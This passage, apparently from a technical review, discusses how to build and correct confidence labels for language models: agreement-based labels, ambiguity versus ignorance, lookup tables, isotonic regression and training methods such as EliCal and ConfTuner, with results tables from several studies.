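Loire, Seine, Rhône, Loire, Garonne, Seine, Loire, Rhône, Seine, Garonne

All ten answers are correct, so the sampled accuracy is 100%. But the most common answers appear only three times each, which gives a label of 30%. The low label reflects the variety of the model's correct answers rather than ignorance. A model that could name only the Seine would get a label of 100%, despite knowing less.

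Now suppose the question is "What is the longest river in France?" and the model gives the same ten answers. Only "Loire" is right, so sampled accuracy is 30% and the low agreement does reflect ignorance. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no formula based only on the distribution of a model's answers can distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Any such distribution perfectly matches one possible set of true answers and badly matches another. Entropy and the gap between the top two answers therefore have the same limitation as the agreement rate. A method that makes the distinction needs further information, such as the wording of the question.

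Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured the effect with 12,000 questions on six subjects, including rivers, awards and political offices. Each question had one, two, four or six right answers. To keep the difficulty similar, they used the same templates and varied details such as the range of years in "Name one person who received this award between these years". The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-70B.

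| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Average agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Average agreement was 3 points above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. Agreement fell by 15 points between the two groups for this model but by less than 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model knows more of the valid answers. Stated confidence hardly changed and was far too high, so training on agreement labels would replace overconfidence with underconfidence on the questions with six right answers.

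Agreement still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80 on single-answer questions and 0.75 on a mixture of all four types. Tomov and colleagues report near-random results for several kinds of uncertainty measure, but they count a model as uncertain unless its answers appear in the same proportions as in a large body of text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, those proportions are 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, so a model that always answers "Elsa" counts as partly uncertain even though it is always right. The smaller drop that Wang and colleagues found is more relevant to confidence labels.

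Ambiguous questions can have the same effect even when they seem to ask for a single answer. The answer to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives this example and estimates that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. The effect may be smaller than for questions that openly ask for several answers, since *MAQA* (2024) found that the AUROC of uncertainty measures fell less on ambiguous questions.

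### What underconfidence costs

Suppose a system sends every answer with less than 50% confidence to a person for review. It would send all ten French rivers, and the person would find nothing to correct. For every mathematics problem with the 40% pattern described earlier, it would also send the majority answer, even though 99 in 100 of these answers would be right if the vote used 40 samples. If the system runs a web search instead of asking a person, the user waits longer for the same answer.

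Hedging can also mislead the reader. A model that turned the 30% label into a hedge would write a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the Loire is a river in France", which is false. This gives the reader a reason to reject the model's correct answer.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues show the same problem in a program that predicts errors. Their baseline program, which used only semantic entropy, gave the Pac-Man answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. A system that withheld answers on this basis would tend to withhold even correct answers to ambiguous questions.

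### Labelling the majority answer by its accuracy

One remedy, used by Steyvers and colleagues, is to replace each agreement rate with the accuracy of majority answers at that rate. If majority answers with 40% agreement are right 95% of the time, the label becomes 95%. This removes the underconfidence as long as users see the majority answer. If they see one new sample instead, the label can be much too high, because when only 40% of samples give the right answer, the other 60% are wrong.

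This remedy also fails when agreement is low for different reasons on different questions. Suppose the agreement rate is 30% on each of 100 questions. Half of the questions have only one right answer, and the leading answer is right on 30% of them. The other half have several right answers, and the leading answer is right on 90% of them. The corrected label for all 100 is 60%, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second. The developer would need a separate correction for each type of question.

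### Counting valid answers together

Another remedy is to put all the valid answers in one cluster, which would give the four rivers a combined share of 100%. With an answer key that lists every valid answer, this share is the sampled accuracy. Without such a key, the developer doesn't know which answers belong in the cluster. Adding up the shares of all clusters gives 100% for every question, and Wang and colleagues confirm that this has an AUROC of 0.50. Counting only clusters with more than a quarter of the samples gave an AUROC of 0.73 on their mixed questions, which was worse than plain agreement.

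Adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to its sampled responses worked slightly better than measuring agreement on the mixed questions (AUROC 0.767 versus 0.753) and about equally well on single-answer questions. The total is high when a few responses hold most of the model's probability, even if they name different rivers, and low when the probability is spread over many responses. However, the method needs access to token probabilities, and a model that alternates between two wrong answers would also get a high total.

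Eikema and colleagues count a sample as agreeing with an answer unless the two contradict each other, which works well for the river questions. "The Loire is a river in France" doesn't contradict "The Seine is a river in France", so every answer gets 100%. When the question is which river is longest, the answers contradict each other, and each "Loire" gets only 22%. The judge can distinguish these cases because it is given the question as well as the answers. But while the rule avoids underconfidence when several answers are right, it causes overconfidence when the model is guessing. If someone asks for any winner of an obscure award and the model invents ten different names, none of the names contradicts another, so all ten are labeled 100%.

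### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to improve their error predictions. They scored the predictions with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding the wrong ones first. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the ratio rose from 0.641 with semantic entropy alone to 0.759. The predicted chance of error for the Pac-Man answer fell to almost zero.

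Recognizing ambiguity may not have caused most of this gain. The classifier was weak, with an AUROC of 0.62 on TriviaQA, and replacing its predictions with the dataset's ambiguity labels raised the ratio only to 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another explanation is that the classifier's output predicts errors for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

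A more direct approach is to make the question specific and measure agreement again. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has the answer Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Their method, CircleClar, works as follows:

1. The model lists all the answers it considers plausible, several times over.
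2. For each answer, it writes a version of the question to which only that answer should be right, such as one that names the 1967 film.
3. It answers each new question several times.
4. The program keeps an answer if it is the most common response to its own question and its share reaches a set threshold.

The share in the last step is an agreement rate for the clarified question. A developer could use it as the confidence label in a training example that contains the clarified question. If the model knows both films, each actor could get a label near 100%, while the original question might have given each about 50%. If no answer gets a high share even after clarification, the low agreement probably reflects ignorance.

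The method is still far from reliable. Tang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ambiguous questions by comparing the answers it kept with the valid answers each model could give to a clarified question. For GPT-5.5, it found exactly the right set on 19.9% of the questions, compared with 17.8% for drawing 50 samples. Some of the apparent errors come from incomplete answer keys. But the method can miss valid answers that the model doesn't list in the first step, and it keeps a wrong answer if the model gives it consistently to the clarified question.

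## Correcting agreement labels with known answers

Agreement labels can be too high or too low, and the samples alone aren't enough to tell which. Known answers to some of the questions make it possible to identify the error and correct the labels.

### Replacing each rate with its observed accuracy

The simplest correction is a lookup table, which Steyvers and colleagues build in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question and compute the agreement rate of the modal answer.
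2. Mark each modal answer right or wrong with the answer key.
3. For each agreement rate, calculate the share of modal answers that are right.
4. Use that share as the confidence label for every question with that rate.

They then add the small random amount described earlier. The table below shows the calculation for 300 invented questions. Its middle row uses an illustration from the paper, in which a rate of 8 out of 10 on MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, becomes a label of 0.35.

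| Agreement | Questions | Modal answers that are right | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| 8 of 10 | 100 | 35 | 80% | 35% |
| 5 of 10 | 100 | 20 | 50% | 20% |

The developer needs known answers for only some of the training questions, because the finished table can label any number of similar questions from their agreement rates alone. If the model is right on 35% of 100 questions at one agreement rate, the standard error of the new label is about 5 percentage points. About 1,000 questions with known answers, spread evenly over ten agreement rates, would therefore give a usable table. Steyvers and colleagues had far more, between 4,950 and 12,032 in each of their three datasets.

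To find out what the lookup contributes, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement rates and again on corrected ones:

| | Untrained | Raw labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, AUROC | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K, AUROC | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro, ECE | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K, ECE | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA, ECE | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

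Training on raw labels produces nearly all of the gain in AUROC, and correcting them with known answers produces much of the gain in calibration. The AUROC result is expected, because AUROC depends only on the order of the labels, which the lookup preserves as long as accuracy rises with agreement. The model trained on raw labels learned their overconfidence, so it was about as badly calibrated as the agreement rates themselves, which had ECEs of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.16 on the same test sets.

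A model can learn its labels inaccurately even when the lookup that produced them is good. On trivia, the raw agreement rates of Llama-3.1-70B were already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03, but after training on corrected labels, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.11.

### How thinning affects these results

The errors of the untrained model look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues removed many unanimous questions from the test sets as well as the training sets. Unanimous questions are mostly the easier ones. Without them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's modal answers fell from 54% to 31% on MMLU-Pro, from 46% to 23% on GSM8K and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. (The low accuracy on grade-school mathematics probably reflects the required format, a bare integer with no written working.)

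A model that is about 90% confident in everything has a much higher ECE on hard questions than on easy ones. On the thinned trivia set, the untrained model was right 49% of the time and had an ECE of 0.41, which implies an average confidence of about 90%. If it were equally confident on the full set, where it would be right about 80% of the time, its ECE would be only about 0.1. The same estimate for MMLU-Pro gives an ECE of about 0.37 instead of 0.61. The correction would still help a great deal on MMLU-Pro, but there may have been little to correct on the full trivia set.

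Thinning doesn't distort the lookup, because randomly removing unanimous questions leaves the share of right answers among the remaining unanimous questions about the same. Thinning can still make the trained model underconfident when questions appear in their natural proportions, as described earlier.

### Whether the correction carries over to new subjects

Steyvers and colleagues also trained each model on all three datasets together and tested it on three datasets it had not seen. TruthfulQA offers a choice between a true answer and a common misconception, MetaMedQA has medical questions, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. The table shows each measure before and after training.

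| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | Llama-3.1-70B, AUROC | Llama-3.1-70B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

AUROC rose in all six cases, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA for both models. At least part of Llama's calibration error there must come from underconfidence rather than overconfidence about misconceptions. After training, Llama was right on 82% of the TruthfulQA questions, so stating 100% confidence every time would have given it an ECE of only 0.18, lower than its measured ECE. Its AUROC would also have been 0.5 instead of 0.67.

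Thinning is a likely cause. Most answers to the mathematics and expert-level questions in the training data were wrong, but about four in five of the models' answers on the test were right. The lookup corrects for how often a model is right on the training questions, and this correction can be wrong for a new subject.

Training on one dataset carried over less reliably to other datasets. After training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini still had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%. But training on MMLU-Pro alone gave an ECE of 0.04 on trivia, slightly better than training on trivia. Developers can't easily predict these results, so it is safest to test calibration on each kind of question users will ask.

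### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

A model that has learned how reliable its answers are should also be able to identify which of two questions it is more likely to get right. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues made 2,000 pairs of questions from each training dataset. The two questions in a pair had different agreement rates, and the desired output identified the one with the higher rate, so these examples need no answer key.

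After training on pairs of questions, GPT-4.1-mini chose the question with the higher agreement rate 72% of the time on MMLU-Pro, up from 57%. This training did not improve the confidence it stated for single answers. On the three new test sets, average ECE stayed the same and average AUROC fell by 0.02, a change small enough to be chance. After training on single answers, the model's choices between paired questions matched the agreement rates slightly less often than before.

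Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines rather than one estimate it can use in both tasks. This reading is reasonable, and it suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to answer one form of question about its confidence. A developer should therefore train on the form users will see.

Training on both tasks together gave better results for single answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC reached 0.76 on TruthfulQA, 0.79 on MetaMedQA and 0.66 on LegalBench, and ECE was 0.13, 0.15 and 0.15. Calibration on TruthfulQA was still worse than before any training. The combined model was trained on more examples, which may explain part of the benefit. For Llama, combined training helped with single answers but gave slightly worse results on comparisons than training on pairs alone.

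### Fitting a curve instead of a table

A lookup table treats each agreement rate separately, so chance can put its entries out of order. Suppose answers with agreement rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% are right 10%, 35%, 30% and 70% of the time. The drop from 35% to 30% is probably noise, but a lookup table would give answers with 60% agreement a lower confidence label than answers with 40% agreement.

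Hager and colleagues avoid this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. Let f(i) be the frequency of answer i among the samples, and let y(i) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method chooses the curve c that minimizes

Σ (y(i) − c(f(i)))², where c may not fall as f rises

Where observed accuracy falls from one group to the next, the method merges those groups and gives them their average accuracy. If the groups in the example are equally large, the 40% and 60% groups both get a label of 32.5%, and the other two keep their own accuracies. Hager and colleagues fit the curve to every distinct answer in the samples, so it can also supply labels for minority answers. Steyvers and colleagues use only modal answers.

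For each of two question sets, they sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions. They then trained the models to express the corrected probabilities using the five phrases described earlier, each of which covers a fifth of the scale. For Llama 3B on SocialIQA, the questions about social situations, AUROC was 0.680 after training on uncorrected frequencies and 0.784 after training on corrected ones.

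This gain is puzzling, because a curve that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two answers. It can only keep their order or make them equal. The likely explanation is the division into five phrases. Take 200 invented answers, half of them with a frequency of 100% and half with a frequency of 85%:

| Frequency | Answers | Right | Phrase without correction | Corrected probability | Phrase with correction |
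|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 85 | Very high | 85% | Very high |
| 85% | 100 | 50 | Very high | 50% | Medium |

The frequencies already distinguish the more reliable group from the less reliable one. Without the correction, however, both groups fall in the top range and get the same phrase, so the phrases have an AUROC of 0.5. The correction moves the groups into different ranges, which gives them different phrases and raises the AUROC to 0.70.

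The results of Steyvers and colleagues support this explanation. Their labels were decimals, which keep such distinctions, and their correction left AUROC almost unchanged. Hager and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, and the labels may also have affected the training. If nearly every uncorrected label is "very high confidence", the model can learn to write that almost every time, as happened in Cacioli's filtered run.

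The table compares the AUROCs of their trained models with those of two alternatives that need no fine-tuning. One asks the untrained model for its confidence, and the other clusters 20 new samples for each question.

| | Asking the untrained model | Clustering 20 samples | Trained model, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ministral 8B | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| MMLU, Llama 3B | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
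| SocialIQA, Ministral 8B | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 |
| SocialIQA, Llama 3B | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 |

The trained models did best in every row with a single answer per question. But they had learned from an answer key, which the other two methods did not use. The comparison also reduces every score to five levels, which may have hurt the clustering method for the same reason that uncorrected labels did badly. Among answers with "high" or "very high" confidence, 76% to 83% were right, compared with 53% to 71% of all answers.

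The correction did not help models that were already well calibrated. AUROC for the small Instruct-T5 model was 0.751 with and without it. For FLAN-T5, the correction lowered AUROC from 0.883 to 0.873. FLAN-T5 had seen the calibration questions in earlier training, so its accuracy on them did not reliably predict its accuracy on new ones. A correction should therefore use known answers to questions that the model has not trained on.

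### What neither a table nor a curve can do

In the first example, 80 of the 100 unanimous answers were right, so the lookup gives all 100 a label of 80%. This lowers their average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16, and a model that learns the new labels will no longer state 100% confidence in these answers. But the 20 wrong answers still have the same label as the 80 right ones, so the correction doesn't make them any easier to find.

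Isotonic regression has the same limit. Both methods use only the agreement rate, so two answers with the same rate always get the same label. More known answers would make the 80% more precise, but they would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

To separate right from wrong answers with the same agreement rate, a method needs other information. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions ask for a single fact, and the other 40 require the model to combine facts from two articles. The model is right on 57 of the 60 but on only 23 of the 40. A method that distinguishes the two kinds of question can label their answers 95% and 57.5%. The average squared error falls further, to 0.13, and the AUROC among these unanimous answers rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Three of the 20 wrong answers still get the 95% label, but the other 17 get the lower one.

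A developer could do this by hand with a separate table for each kind of question, as Steyvers and colleagues do for each dataset. But each table needs its own known answers, and the developer has to guess which differences between questions matter.

### A second training stage

Ni and colleagues let the network find those differences. Their method, EliCal, starts with the agreement-trained network described earlier, which reads a question and outputs a number before the model answers. In a second stage, they continue training the same weights on a much smaller set of questions, with sampled accuracy as the target:

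loss = average of (output − sampled accuracy)²

The output depends on the network's internal activations, so it can differ between two questions with the same agreement rate. If the model gives consistent but wrong answers to a certain kind of question, this stage can teach the network to lower its output for such questions.

Ni and colleagues used 1,000 known answers. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B after each kind of training.

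| Question set | Agreement only | 1,000 known answers only | Agreement, then 1,000 known answers | All 567,647 known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.779 | 0.722 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.688 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| HotpotQA | 0.773 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.544 | 0.762 | 0.821 | 0.840 |
| ParaRel | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.862 |

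With 1,000 known answers, the second stage closed almost nine tenths of the gap between agreement alone and training on all the known answers. It also improved calibration, with an average ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for agreement alone and 0.15 for the 1,000 known answers alone.

The largest gains came on 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel, where agreement had predicted correctness poorly. AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.821. Fitting a curve to the agreement-trained outputs could not have produced this rise, because it would have kept their order, so the network must have used other information about the questions.

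Agreement training is useful on most questions, and a few known answers can teach the network where not to rely on agreement. On TriviaQA, agreement training alone did nearly as well as both stages together, while training on the 1,000 known answers alone did badly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, training on the known answers alone reached 0.762, and agreement training added about 0.06.

The gain depends on the model. For Llama-3-8B, training on agreement and then on 1,000 known answers gave an average AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.749 for the 1,000 known answers alone and 0.833 for all the known answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, training on agreement first slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.771 to 0.748. On three of the five datasets, agreement among 20 new samples ranked Llama's answers better than the two-stage network did.

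On five further question sets, the two-stage network for Qwen2.5-7B had an average AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.773 for a network trained only on the 1,000 known answers. Most of these questions also come from Wikipedia and have short free-form answers, so they are not very different from the training data. MMLU is a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. On MMLU, the network that had first learned agreement did better than the one that hadn't, even when both had trained on all the known answers, which is the best evidence that agreement training does more than reduce the number of known answers needed.

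The same two stages could also train a model to write its confidence as text, but Ni and colleagues did not test this.

### Training directly on right and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that agreement labels are unnecessary. Their method, ConfTuner, has the model answer each question once and state its confidence, then trains it only on whether the answer was right.

Ordinary fine-tuning would work poorly with such targets, because under greedy decoding the model writes the most common label rather than the average. If it is right on 70% of a group of questions it cannot distinguish, it would write "100%" for all of them.

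ConfTuner instead uses a loss that takes account of the size of each number. Let q(i) be the probability that the model gives to writing i%, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = Σ q(i) × (y − i/100)², where i runs from 0 to 100

As with squared error on noisy agreement labels, the average loss over many such questions is smallest when the written confidence is as close as possible to the share of answers that are right. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. In the example, writing "100%" gives an average loss of 0.30 and writing "70%" gives 0.21, so training moves the model toward "70%" although no training example contains that number.

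Wang and colleagues, whose study of small reasoning models appeared earlier, provide evidence that the loss matters. They used ordinary fine-tuning on text to train Qwen3-8B with several kinds of confidence label. On mathematics, plain right-or-wrong labels gave an AUROC of 0.681 and a Brier score of 0.325. Sampled accuracy gave 0.733 and 0.199. The best label was a mixture:

label = 0.5 × sampled accuracy + 0.5 × y

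If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, right solutions are labelled 65% and wrong ones 15%. The labels still average 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%, but they also separate right solutions from wrong ones. The method reached an AUROC of 0.797 and a Brier score of 0.177. It did less well outside mathematics. Fine-tuning on a larger training set built in the same way cut ECE on eight general question sets from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Wang and colleagues use this fine-tuning to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which raised AUROC again.

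Li and colleagues trained ConfTuner on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four Nvidia A40 processors. They compared it with *SaySelf*, whose training data came from nine million responses. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| | Untrained, ECE | *SaySelf*, ECE | ConfTuner, ECE | Untrained, AUROC | *SaySelf*, AUROC | ConfTuner, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
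| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.681 |

ConfTuner had the best averages for all three models, though Qwen remained badly overconfident. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.42, even though its training questions came from that dataset. A proper scoring rule makes the loss lowest when stated confidence matches the chance of being correct, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point.

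The comparison with *SaySelf* is limited. Li and colleagues trained three different models on the original *SaySelf* data, whose confidence labels describe Mistral 7B and were therefore wrong for the new models. *SaySelf* also keeps only correct answers as targets. Wang and colleagues tested a similar target, and its AUROC of 0.577 has the same problem because it came from correct responses only. Neither study tested ConfTuner or the mixed label against agreement labels corrected with a lookup.

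ConfTuner improved calibration on TruthfulQA, while the lookup of Steyvers and colleagues made it worse. ConfTuner reduced Llama's ECE from 0.38 to 0.20 on a version of the test where the untrained model was right only 37% of the time, so lowering its confidence helped. Steyvers and colleagues used a two-option version, where the models were right about 80% of the time, and lowering their confidence probably caused the harm.

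ConfTuner's gains also carried over to a new way of stating confidence. After training on percentages, Llama rated its answers "low", "medium" or "high" with an average AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.572 before training. This transfer is easier than the one from single answers to pairs, because the model still judges only one answer.

### Which method suits which answer key

All of these methods need known answers, but they differ greatly in how many they used and how much sampling they required.

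| Method | Questions with known answers | Questions used for agreement only | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, Steyvers and colleagues | 25,719 | None | 10 |
| Isotonic regression, Hager and colleagues | 20,000 for each question set | None | 100 |
| Two-stage training, Ni and colleagues | 1,000 | About 567,000 | 20 |
| ConfTuner, Li and colleagues | 2,000 | None | 1 |

ConfTuner uses by far the least computation, and its 2,000 known answers are not many more than EliCal's 1,000. If a developer has a few thousand known answers to the kinds of question that users ask, sampling millions of answers first is hard to justify.

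Ni and colleagues provide the best test of whether agreement training is worth adding, because they varied the number of known answers and kept the model and the loss the same. Their loss, squared error, is also a proper scoring rule, so training on known answers alone closely resembles ConfTuner. Training on agreement before known answers raised the average AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B by 0.11 with 1,000 known answers, but by only 0.003 with all 567,647. Li and colleagues are therefore right that a large answer key makes agreement labels nearly unnecessary on questions like those in the key, though the labels can still help a great deal when the key is small.

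The variety of the known answers matters as well as their number. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.04 when Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, and 0.23 when they trained it on mathematics problems. A developer whose known answers cover only one subject could use agreement labels for the others, but would still need some known answers in each subject to check whether the resulting confidence is reliable.
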